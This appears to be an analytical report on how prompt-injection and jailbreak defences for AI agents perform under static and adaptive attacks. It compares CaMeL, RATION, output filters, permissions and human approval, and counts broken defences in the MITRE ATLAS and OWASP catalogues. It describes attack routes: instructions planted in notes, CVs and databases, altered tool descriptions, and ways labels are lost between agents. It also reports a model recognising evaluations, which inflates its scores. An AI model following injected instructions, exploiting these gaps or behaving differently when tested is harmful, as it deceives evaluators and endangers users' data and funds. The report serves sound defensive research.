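The setting can affect test results as much as the model does. VentureBeat compared results in Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A buyer who saw only the coding result could have badly underestimated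 the risk of letting the model operate a desktop.

Later models have done much better in some of these settings. The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. By the calculation used earlier for the recruiter's filter, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as about 2.3% for similar scenarios and attackers.

### When the attacker is a better model

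In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the scores would stay low against a stronger attacker. Groups of AI agents attacked seven models in 100 invented scenarios, making up to 320 attempts per scenario and adapting to each model's responses. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the agents succeeded when they ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study.

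| Defending model | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download. They have almost no resistance to this attacker, while Gemini 4 Argon has quite a lot. That difference should matter to a buyer, and calling all seven models "broken" would hide it. However, the attacker's success rate against Argon more than doubled between 150 and 320 attempts, and nothing in the results suggests that it was levelling off.

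The success rate depended heavily on the attacker's ability. Attacking agents that ran on any of the three Gemini Flash models failed against Argon in all 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. From these results alone, a tester could have put the success rate at no more than about 3%, but it was 13% when Argon was the attacker.

Attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 27% of scenarios when the attacker was another copy of the same model, and in 66% when the attacker was Argon. A product that held up well in spring may therefore be much easier to attack in autumn because a new model has come out, even if its safeguards haven't changed.

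These rates don't estimate the risk to someone using Gemini, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model and gave the attacker harmless goals, such as recording a health measurement while the user was booking a tutor. A model might go along with that but refuse to send a stranger the user's passwords. Harmless goals were the better choice for the researchers' purpose, which was to test whether models obey instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether they recognise danger. The researchers also argue that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps into something harmful.

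One smaller test left Google's outside defences on. Attacking agents running on GLM-5.3 had 25 queries per scenario against Gemini 3.6 Flash and succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios (7.5%). The test can't show how much of the drop from 99% was due to the outside defences, because the attacker was also weaker, had far fewer queries and pursued different goals.

The scores below 1% are compatible with the 34% for Argon because the low scores come from replayed attacks and the 34% comes from adaptive ones. For the recruiter, the low scores may be more relevant for now, since few candidates will use a team of agents to attack a CV screener. But the low scores would be a bad basis for giving an agent access to a company's bank account.

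### What developers' own tests can and can't establish

Developers are in some ways the best people to test their own products. They can make hundreds of thousands of attempts without having their accounts closed. They can also switch each layer on and off to see what it contributes, which is why the Opus 4.6 comparison with and without safeguards is useful. And they can build attackers too dangerous to release. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker that outsiders could reproduce, and it succeeded in just 2 of the 80 AgentDojo scenarios. An outsider relying on that attacker could easily have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

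A developer can also guard against training a model to pass one particular test. Half the prompts in OpenAI's static jailbreak tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. High scores on that half are better evidence of general resistance to jailbreaks than high scores on familiar attacks.

The company selling the model also chooses the scenarios, the number of tries and what to publish, which can mislead a buyer even if the company is honest. OpenAI sensibly dropped two older injection tests because recent models were close to perfect on them, but this makes scores in successive cards harder to compare. A company also may not have tested the setting in which a particular customer will use the model.

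Outside involvement in testing helps. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who reported on the contest with 13 models, included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as from the British and American government institutes. Anthropic's system card also covers external red teaming and a live bug bounty. Still, outsiders normally test what a company gives them access to, and the November study shows that a company's own researchers can produce the least flattering results.

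Tests may also become less realistic as models improve. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of the model recognising when it is being evaluated in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its scores will overstate its resistance in ordinary use.

A test result applies only to the model version tested, and the next version isn't always better. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, less than 11 weeks after the one for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse and partly made up for it by adjusting what the new models refuse.

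## What tests show about limits outside the model

A capable attacker can fool almost any current model some of the time, so the damage depends on what a fooled model can do. Ordinary software can limit what it can do by withholding permissions, keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions, checking outputs, capping requests or waiting for a person's approval. None of these controls relies on the model recognising an attack. They can still fail if the software has gaps or the rules miss something important, and they can stop the agent from doing useful work.

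### Permissions

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires, and the hard part is working out which those are. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) tested coding agents under a permission policy generated for each specific task. The agents completed the task in 68 of 75 runs but carried out the attacker's action in 33 of 75. Each policy covered the whole task, so if the part of the system that repairs code needed to write to a file, the part that only runs code could write to it too. The paper proposes giving each part its own permissions.

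*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter limit called a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside content, the system picks the tools that the user's request seems to need and withholds the rest. On AgentDojo, this lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 62.5% to 3.4%. But the agent, built on GPT-4.1, completed only 34.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.0%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, attack success fell from 53.7% to zero, but the agent completed no ordinary tasks.

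Some evidence for permissions is a risk score instead of a test result. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for assessing the risks of a particular AI system and applies it to an imagined booking business, where the owner's agent can change the customer database. In one scenario, the owner asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and the agent's command cancels the paid ones too. This scenario has a risk score of 6. Giving the agent a read-only database role, which lets it look up records but not change them, lowers the score to 3.

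The drop from 6 to 3 reflects the analysts' judgment, not a measured halving of the risk. They rated the error as moderately likely and its impact as high, which a lookup table converts into a 6. They judged that the read-only role would make the likelihood low, which gives a 3. No high-impact scenario can score below 3, so a control that prevented every such error would get the same score as one that prevented most of them. The scenario also has no attacker, so the lower score provides very little evidence about prompt injection.

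There is still good reason to expect the read-only role to work, because the database will refuse the change whatever the model writes. An assessor can check for ways this might fail. In the imagined business, for example, a file in the agent's workspace contains the production database credentials, so the assessor should check whether the agent could log in with those instead. The owner would also have to cancel the unpaid bookings some other way, a drawback that the score leaves out.

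The reasoning behind such scores can be more useful than the numbers. In another scenario, a customer hides instructions in a support email to steal other customers' data. The score stays at 9 when the owner runs the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access. Van hamme and colleagues explain that the agent could still send the data out by email or chat, because those tools run outside the sandbox. From this explanation, the owner can see which routes to close next.

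### CaMeL on one email task

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left this kind of defence out of their retests. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how CaMeL works.

Suppose a recruiter tells an agent to find the hiring manager's address in Monday's meeting notes and email her the shortlist. An attacker has added text to the notes that gives a false address and tells the agent to send every CV there as well. CaMeL would handle the task as follows:

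1. A planning model receives the recruiter's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the address, opens the shortlist and emails it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the notes and stores their text without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns an address. The instruction to send every CV has no effect, because the program has no such step and this model can't add one. But the model may well return the false address.
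4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address gets a label showing that it came from the notes. The shortlist's label allows only the recruiter and the hiring team to read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a rule that private data may go only to people allowed to read it. The attacker isn't one of the shortlist's permitted readers, so the interpreter refuses to send the email.

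The fixed program stops the theft of the CVs, and the rule stops the shortlist from going to the false address. Without the rule, the agent would follow its plan exactly and still email the shortlist to the attacker.

A simpler rule that allowed emails only to addresses the recruiter typed would also stop the attacker. But it would block the email even when the notes were genuine, because the recruiter asked the agent to look up the address.

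### What CaMeL guarantees and what it leaves exposed

The main guarantee is that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan, but it can still affect which planned actions the program takes. If the plan says to email the deputy when the manager is away, an attacker who edits the notes can make the agent email the deputy.

CaMeL's guarantee depends on several assumptions. Nikolaou and colleagues list the user's request, the system's own prompts and the output of some tools as trusted. The interpreter must also track the labels correctly, and someone must have written suitable rules. Because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, it doesn't defend against jailbreaks.

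CaMeL also wouldn't solve the recruiter's original problem with CVs. If a hidden line in a CV gets the candidate a high score, the program still receives the kind of value it expects at that step, so the score breaks no rule.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a similar limit in their own defence in *The LLMbda Calculus*, which also tracks where data came from. The defence failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both times, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file requested, and the attacker had changed the file. The software cannot tell the attacker's request from the one the user wanted, so it can stop this attack only by refusing all payments based on files.

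Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. In some cases, inserting an untrusted value into longer text made the software treat it as trusted. Another gap arises when a program skips a step. Suppose a program changes a public note only when a bank balance is low. If the note stays the same, a reader can infer that the balance is high. The interpreter still releases the note because it never ran the line that would have labelled the note as secret. Better software could close such gaps, but CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is complete, and its developers have called for work on such a proof.

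The guarantee can also fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database and another to email a summary to a colleague. They planted an instruction in the database, and the coordinating agent passed it on in the summary it gave the emailing agent. Because the emailing agent takes the coordinating agent's messages as its user's request, its planning model treated the instruction as trusted and added an email to an outside address.

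Each agent followed CaMeL's design, but the label marking data as untrusted was lost between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. Across five models, fixed attacks succeeded in 12.9% of test cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark even without CaMeL, so its results couldn't show any benefit. The researchers warn that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed more often.

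### How many tasks CaMeL loses

Planning before reading hurts an agent's performance when the right next step depends on what it finds. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on 112 multi-step professional tasks. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They set no security rules, so the separation alone caused these losses.

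Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Without rules, it completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. Adding rules reduced this to 18 with either model.

The rules blocked few additional attacks in this test. Across the two models, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without the rules and in none of 588 with them. In about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would include, so the fixed plan was generally enough to stop it.

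The rules are still worth having. AgentDojo is older than CaMeL, so its standard attacks weren't designed to beat CaMeL. An attacker who knew about the fixed plan would probably try to change values within it, such as the hiring manager's address, and only the rules protect those values.

Du and colleagues ran CaMeL on four benchmarks, also with fixed attacks:

| Benchmark | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with CaMeL | Attack success rate by run, without and with CaMeL |
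|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 86.0%, 42.5% | 62.5%, 0.2% |
| AgentDyn | 68.3%, 0.0% | 53.7%, 0.2% |
| ASB | 77.8%, 44.8% | 46.8%, 19.0% |
| DTap | 80.7%, 68.7% | 38.7%, 28.4% |

In the AgentDojo row, security is excellent, but about half the work goes undone. On AgentDyn, where an agent has to change its plans in response to what it finds, CaMeL completed no tasks, so its low attack success rate there is little evidence of a useful defense.

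The other two rows are weaker evidence about CaMeL itself. For ASB, the researchers switched off the parts that need manual configuration, and for DTap they used a version that only approximates data tracking. Some DTap attacks also alter tool descriptions, which CaMeL's planning model treats as trusted. These rows still show how much protection a buyer might lose by installing a simplified version of CaMeL or using it where its assumptions don't hold.

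### A filter that leaked nothing

A much simpler control is to check the model's reply for secrets before the user sees it. Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested this in April 2026 in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including a login token, into the system prompt of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacking program built on the same model tried to extract them, making ten attempts per round and learning from the replies.

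They tested nine configurations. Each reply received a leak score from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret revealed and smaller amounts for the bot's name or passages copied from the prompt. The results below define "broken" as a score of at least 0.9, which usually requires all three secrets.

| Configuration | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| No defence | 9 |
| Checks on the user's input | 39 |
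| Security instructions | 49 |
| Markers around the user's input | 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 |
| Security instructions before and after the input | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | Not broken in 500 |
| Output filter alone | Not broken in 500 |
| All defences together | Not broken in 500 |

The output filter is a fixed rule that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each (three with the filter alone and three with all the defences), or 30,000 in total, so the 15,000 may refer to each configuration.

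Either number makes the result look stronger than it is. The filter blocked exact copies of text from the prompt, and the scoring program looked for exact copies of the secrets and other prompt text, so a reply that got past the filter was almost certain to score zero. Both would have missed a secret disclosed in reworded or encoded form, and Deep and colleagues acknowledge that they could miss such leaks.

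This also meant that the attacker could adapt to the model but barely to the filter. The program could try anything, but it chose which attempts to build on largely by their leak scores. An attempt that got an encoded secret past the filter would have scored zero, so the program was unlikely to develop it further. A better test would have the attacker submit the secret at the end and check whether it was right, however the attacker had obtained it.

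The result supports the narrow claim that the filter reliably stops a chatbot from repeating a known piece of text word for word. This is useful, but the filter wouldn't stop an agent from sending money to the wrong person or giving a CV an undeserved score. Deep and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary replies the filter blocked. They advise keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether, which is safer.

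Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but by the 0.9 threshold, the combination without the output filter did not. It leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, with a highest score of 0.1, too low to include even one secret. The checks on user input also complicate the conclusion, because they were partly fixed rules in ordinary code and still broke sooner than any other defence. A check in code helps only if the code can list what it needs to block, which is feasible for three known secrets but not for every way of asking for them. Most of the team work at Swept AI, which sells security testing, and their paper recommends tools like the company's own, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

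### Limits set for each task

RATION, which Du and colleagues developed mainly at the AI company Perplexity, tries to restrict an agent without fixing its whole plan in advance. Before the task starts, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum payment, and assigns the task to a category. Records of similar past tasks determine which tools the agent may use and how much activity is normal.

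Ordinary software then checks each action and blocks any that violates a limit from the request or uses a tool outside the list. If the agent is only more active than usual, the software pauses the action and tells the agent to reconsider. The agent can propose the same action again, and each pause raises the activity threshold by half. This last check therefore relies partly on the model, which the attacker may have fooled.

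Du and colleagues switched on the limits one group at a time. The table shows the share of attacked runs in which fixed attacks succeeded on AgentDyn and on the telecom tasks in DTap.

| Limits in use | AgentDyn | DTap telecom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Limits on single actions, from the request | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Limits on totals added | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| List of permitted tools added | 5.9% | 6.4% |
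| Activity thresholds added | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Most of the benefit came from limits that the software enforces strictly. With all of these limits on, the agent completed 63.3% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks, compared with 68.3% without RATION. CaMeL completed none, but it guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action, which RATION does not.

The researchers also ran an adaptive test, but only on the telecom tasks. The two attacking programs had a description of RATION, got feedback on what the agent and the defence did after each attempt, and could run the agent up to 200 times per task. They succeeded in 12.0% and 15.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% for the fixed attacks.

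All the successful adaptive attacks altered tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. In one case, the agent looked up the correct bill of $75.89 but told the user it was $80.00. RATION checks the agent's actions but not whether its statements are true, so it did not block the false amount. When the researchers restored the original tool descriptions before each run and let both programs adapt again, each program succeeded in only 1.2% of cases.

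This is better evidence than a static test would give, and it led to a useful repair. But RATION's developers ran the test themselves, on one of DTap's 14 domains, and used GPT-5.4 for both the attacker and the agent. Kurakin and colleagues found that a stronger attacking model can make a large difference, so the 1.2% may not hold against one.

The test also can't be used to rank RATION against the other defences, because Du and colleagues developed the attacks against RATION and replayed them against the others without adapting them. For example, CaMeL's 38.0% in the search-based test comes from a replayed attack on the simplified version.

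RATION may complete fewer ordinary tasks without good records. In the main tests, its lists and thresholds came from other tasks in the same benchmark. When the researchers derived them from invented requests instead, attacks remained rare, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 63.3% to 53.3% on AgentDyn and from 80.0% to 48.3% on ASB. A company installing RATION for a new kind of work might see similar losses at first.

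### Limits on the number of queries

A query limit can help when an attack needs many attempts. In the study by Deep and colleagues, the attacker needed about 390 attempts to break the weakest single defence and about 2,770 to break the strongest. With a limit of 100 attempts per account, the attacker would have needed four accounts for the weakest and 28 for the strongest. These numbers are rough, since they seem to come from one run per defence.

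The same limit would have been little use without another defence, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both disclosed everything within 100 attempts when they had no added protection. One of the defended configurations reached a score of 0.7 within the first 250 attempts, which probably means that two of the three secrets had leaked by then.

MITRE warns that query limits may do nothing against attacks that need few requests. A well-practised attacker may need only one. The limits are also badly suited to indirect prompt injection. When a recruiter uses software to screen CVs, for example, the attacker only supplies a CV and the recruiter's software makes the requests. If 1,000 companies use the same screening software, one malicious CV can reach all of them without any company seeing an unusual number of queries.

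Limits on what an agent does can help in those cases. A cap of three emails per task or $200 per payment still applies if the first injection works. In the RATION tests, adding limits on totals to limits on single actions reduced attack success on AgentDyn from 22.4% to 9.1%. Neither that study nor the work on CaMeL includes a comparable experiment on ordinary query limits.

### Human approval

Asking a person to approve risky actions seems like an obvious safeguard, especially when a strict rule would block too much useful work. Du and colleagues suggest that RATION could ask the user what to do when an action violates its policy. Garby and colleagues report that the developers of TypeGuard, a similar defence, made a similar suggestion after its rules cut completed workplace-chat tasks from 15 of 21 to 8.

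None of these researchers measured how well human approval works. Their tests ran automatically, with nobody to approve or refuse anything. MATRA also lists human confirmation as a way to protect a database, but gives it no separate score. The benefit of human approval therefore remains an assumption in all this work, even where the software around it has been tested thousands of times.

A useful measurement would include at least how often people refuse harmful requests and how often they refuse ordinary ones. The overall approval rate isn't enough. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times in a month and two of the requests come from attackers. A careful person who refuses only those two will have an approval rate of 99.8%. Someone who approves everything without reading will have a rate of 100%, and will be right 99.8% of the time despite missing both attacks.

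An organisation could test whether its staff catch bad requests by planting harmless imitations among the real ones. The imitations would have to be rare, because people who expect one every few minutes will probably read more carefully than usual, so collecting enough results would take time. If staff caught all 60 planted requests, and each was an independent test, the true miss rate could still be nearly 5%.

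The result would also depend on what the approval screen shows. A recruiter who sees only "Send shortlist?" will probably click yes. Showing the address and that it came from the meeting notes rather than the company directory would give the recruiter a better chance of noticing the problem. CaMeL's labels already contain that information, but somebody would still have to test whether people use it.

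Ordinary software, not the model, also has to control when approval is required. MITRE suggests instructing the model to seek approval before risky actions, but an attacker who can fool the model may be able to make it skip that step. If the email tool won't run until the recruiter clicks to approve, the attacker has to fool the recruiter as well.

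## Counting how many recommended controls were broken

Neither ATLAS nor the MIT database includes a count of the recommended controls against prompt-level attacks that have been broken. Medical researchers have made similar counts of standard treatments that later trials contradicted.

*A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Barcha Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) covers 88 studies and lists the effectiveness each one reported, along with the models and attacks used. It also marks which defences are open source, which helps anyone who wants to attack them again. But an original result, such as MetaSecAlign's 2%, doesn't show whether the defence was later broken.

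Anyone who wants a count therefore has to match catalogue entries to published tests. The count below is small in scope, and its result depends much more on a few choices than on the arithmetic.

### How to make the count

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the catalogue and its version.
2. List the entries aimed at prompt-level attacks.
3. Link each entry to named defences, and assign each defence to the one entry that fits it best.
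4. Mark each defence as untested, tested only statically, held under an adaptive test, or broken.
5. Compare the date of each break with the date of the entry's last revision.

The count depends on the catalogue's version because catalogues grow. MITRE ATLAS listed 26 mitigations in September 2025 and 37 by July 2026. Of the seven entries now linked to prompt injection, five existed in September 2025, and three of those five cover defences that researchers have broken. If the links were the same then, the share of entries covering broken defences has fallen from 3 in 5 to 3 in 7 without any control improving.

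"OWASP" is also too vague, because the organisation publishes several lists. Its *Input threats*, for example, is separate from the Top 10 and covers attacks on image classifiers as well as prompt injection. The count below uses the Top 10's 2025 edition, published in November 2024, because people have had little time to break the controls recommended in the August 2026 edition.

It is hard to choose which entries to count, because MITRE links seven mitigations to prompt injection and six others to the misuse of an agent's tools, which is often the purpose of an injection. The six are three kinds of permission settings, human approval, separation of an agent's components, and restrictions on tools once untrusted data is present. MITRE's entry for the last of these begins by explaining that untrusted data can contain prompt injections. Counting only the mitigations formally linked to prompt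 injection would therefore leave out most of the controls that still work when the model follows an injected instruction.

The count covers 24 named defences. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 and Zhan and colleagues retested eight, for a total of 18 because two were in both sets. The other six are RETA, RATION, CaMeL, Constitutional Classifiers++, the tool filter that Du and colleagues tested, and the output filter that Deep and colleagues tested. These six are a convenience sample, included because they did well or because the retests didn't cover their kind of defence, so they lower the share of defences counted as broken.

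A control counts as broken if an attack succeeded in more than half of the test cases in at least one adaptive test. When results differ between tests, the highest attack success rate counts, because a real attacker can choose the most effective method. MetaSecAlign therefore counts as broken, even though a weaker attacker succeeded in only 25% of cases.

Three defences need a different measure. Data Sentinel counts as broken because the attack evaded it every time. Constitutional Classifiers++ counts as having held because no technique got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The output filter also counts as having held because no reply reached the leak score that marks a break in Deep and colleagues' results.

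### The count for ATLAS and OWASP

The ATLAS table includes the seven entries linked to prompt injection and the two others for which the count has a named defence.

| ATLAS entry, July 2026 | Broken | Held under an adaptive test | Tested only statically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control in production (M0019) | None | None | None |
| Guardrails (M0020) | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor, Data Sentinel, MELON, perplexity filter, detection by a language model, paraphrasing | Constitutional Classifiers++, output filter | None |
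| Guidelines (M0021) | Spotlighting, sandwiching, RPO, plain warning, delimiters | None | None |
| Model alignment (M0022) | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign, fine-tuning on resisted injections | RETA | None |
| Telemetry logging (M0024) | None | None | None |
| Input and output validation for agents (M0033) | None | RATION | None |
| AI red team (M0035) | None | None | None |
| Permissions for single-user agents (M0027) | None | None | Tool filter |
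| Restricting tools on untrusted data (M0030) | None | None | CaMeL |

That gives 18 broken, four held and two tested only statically.

A row with no defences doesn't show whether the control works. Logging has no attack success rate, and red teaming is a way of finding failures, so nobody can break either in the sense used here. Human approval could be tested, but none of the studies behind this count measured it.

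Some of the assignments are debatable. The validation entry includes cleaning data "to remove potential injections", which fairly describes a filter on retrieved documents. If PromptGuard and similar filters counted there too, four of the seven linked entries would contain a broken defence instead of three. RATION could equally go under guardrails, because it checks tool calls before they run.

A stricter assessor might also move the output filter to the last column, since the attacker in that test could barely adapt to it. The proportion of adaptively tested defences that were broken would then be 18 of 21 instead of 18 of 22.

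For OWASP, the seven measures in the 2025 entry on prompt injection give the following counts:

| OWASP measure, 2025 edition | Broken | Held | Static only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain the model's behaviour | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Define and validate output formats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter inputs and outputs | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Enforce least privilege | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Require human approval for high-risk actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
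| Separate and identify external content | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Test with simulated attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Spotlighting, delimiters and CaMeL now fall under OWASP's measure on external content, while sandwiching, RPO and the plain warning fall under its measure on constraining behaviour. This count leaves out the five defences that train the model because none of OWASP's seven measures covers training.

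In each catalogue, 82% of the defences with an adaptive test were broken (18 of 22 in one and 14 of 17 in the other). Both figures come from the same tests, so their agreement adds no evidence.

### Rates from 8% to 100%

The ATLAS evidence can support almost any headline, depending on what one counts:

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| All ATLAS entries that contain a defence broken in this count | 3 of 37 (8%) |
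| Entries linked to prompt injection in which every adaptively tested defence broke | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Entries linked to prompt injection or tool misuse that contain a broken defence | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Entries linked to prompt injection that contain a broken defence | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| All named defences | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Named defences with an adaptive test | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Named defences in the two retests | 18 of 18 (100%) |

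The 8% is the least useful figure because most of the 37 entries address other problems, such as stolen models and poisoned training data, and nobody looked for breaks in those entries for this count.

The last two rows are the most informative to compare. All 18 breaks come from the two retests, which were designed to break defences. Only the teams that built them, or people working with those teams, have tested the four defences that held. These four may be better defences, but RETA, at least, faced a search attack too weak to break MetaSecAlign, so "held" is provisional.

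Moving the threshold changes the result as well. Among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, using the highest rate for each:

- all 12 are broken at a threshold of more than 50%;
- 11 are broken at 90% or more, with PIGuard the exception at 71%;
- eight are broken at 95% or more;
- three are broken if the attack has to succeed every time.

The count also depends on whether the threshold is "at least 90%" or "more than 90%", because Protect AI and Model Armor both came out at 90%.

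At the other extreme, if a single successful attack counted as a break, RETA and RATION would also be broken, bringing the total to 20 of 22. The result also depends on the model, since the attack success rates against Spotlighting and PIGuard were both just under 50% on GPT-5 Mini.

As a single summary figure, 18 of 22 would be the least bad choice, because it excludes defences that nobody has attacked adaptively. It would still need to be reported with the threshold and the list of defences.

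### Did the breaks come before the last revision?

The compilers had a chance to respond if researchers broke a defence before the entry's last edit, but they can hardly be blamed for missing a later break.

MITRE last revised its entries for guardrails and guidelines on 31 July 2026, after all the breaks of those two controls had been reported. Both retests appeared in 2025.

The revision date on the model alignment entry must be wrong. The entry is marked as last revised on 31 July 2025, but it cites two papers from May and June 2026. The correct date may be 31 July 2026, when MITRE revised many other entries. If so, this revision also came after the defences were broken, whereas the listed date would put it about two months before Nasr and colleagues broke three of the defences under this entry.

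The creation dates are unreliable too. The file dates the guardrails and guidelines entries to 12 March 2025, but a copy of MITRE's list stored in November 2024 already contains both. For a count like this, it is safer to save copies of the catalogue and compare their wording than to rely on the date fields.

Old copies can also be misread. In the one from November 2024, every link from guardrails and guidelines to an attack technique has the tag "almost-certain". Links from other mitigations have the same tag, so it more likely expresses confidence that the link belongs in the data than confidence that guardrails stop prompt injection. The July 2026 file doesn't have the tag.

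OWASP released its 2025 edition in November 2024, researchers published the retests in 2025, and OWASP replaced the edition in August 2026.

MITRE doesn't name any of the 18 broken defences as a product or research method. The closest match is the plain warning. MITRE suggests instructing the model to treat external content as untrusted data, which is more or less what Zhan and colleagues tested and broke. For most of the others, "a recommended control was broken" means that the broken control was of a kind MITRE recommends.

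### What 12 of 12 and 8 of 8 imply

Twelve breaks in 12 attempts would be good evidence that nearly every defence of this kind can be broken if the defences had been sampled at random.

Suppose a share *p* of all published defences is breakable, and a team picks *n* of them at random. The chance that all *n* break is *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the one-sided 95% lower bound on *p*:

- for 12 of 12, *p* = 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%;
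- for 8 of 8, *p* = 0.05^(1/8), or about 69%;
- for the 18 distinct defences together, *p* = 0.05^(1/18), or about 85%.

The reasoning is the same as for the recruiter's filter that blocked 300 attempts out of 300, except that here it gives a minimum instead of a maximum.

But these defences were not a random sample. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out defences that fix an agent's plan in advance. That was reasonable for a study of misleading tests, but it excluded the defences most likely to hold. If they had included one such defence and it had held, the result would have been 12 of 13 broken, and the lower bound would have dropped from 78% to 68%.

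Without random sampling, the 18 breaks show very little about other defences. Suppose the 88 studies in the review by Barcha Correia and colleagues describe 88 different defences, including all 18 broken ones. Then at least 18 of the 88, or 20%, are breakable, and the other 70 could all be excellent. I doubt that anyone who has read the retests believes they are, but the bound of 85% doesn't rule it out.

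Some of the 18 also work in similar ways. Delimiters are close to one form of Spotlighting, and several of the filters are small classifiers trained on similar data, so one weakness may explain several breaks. If the 18 represent only eight independent ideas, the bound goes back to 69%, even if they were sampled randomly.

Selective publication adds another bias. If a team attacks 20 defences, breaks 12 and writes a paper about only those 12, readers see a 100% break rate when the true rate was 60%. There is no sign that either retest worked this way, but across the field, papers reporting failed attacks are harder to publish and less fun to write.

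The counts can also miss some breakable defences, because an attack can fail when the attacker is weak or runs out of money. Assessors can best use the runs of successful attacks as a starting expectation that a new filter or protective instruction backed only by a static test will probably break when a strong attacker adapts. These results don't justify attaching a figure like 78% to that expectation, and they provide very little evidence about CaMeL.

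### The earlier record on image classifiers

Researchers had the same experience earlier with image classifiers. An attacker can change the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person notices nothing, yet the classifier mislabels it. These altered images are called adversarial examples, and from about 2014 researchers published a series of defences against them.

Defensive distillation was among the best-known defenses. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, who published it in 2016, trained one network to give a spread of probabilities across labels instead of near-certainty about one. They then trained a second network on those probabilities. The second network's output hardly changed when the input changed a little, which gave attack programs almost no information about how to alter the input. On one dataset, the attack success rate fell from about 95% to under 0.5%.

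Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke defensive distillation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017). Their attacks succeeded 100% of the time, with or without it. The defence had hidden the signal that earlier attacks relied on without removing the weakness. In another paper that year, they got past all ten of the methods they tested for detecting adversarial examples.

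Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner followed in 2018 with *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and broke six completely and one partly. The two they did not break both used adversarial training, which means training the classifier on fresh attacks.

This is the most useful count in the record because it covers the defences of a certain type from one conference, rather than targets picked because they looked promising. It is also the only one of these counts that includes defences that were not broken. The share broken is 78% if the partial break counts and 67% if it doesn't.

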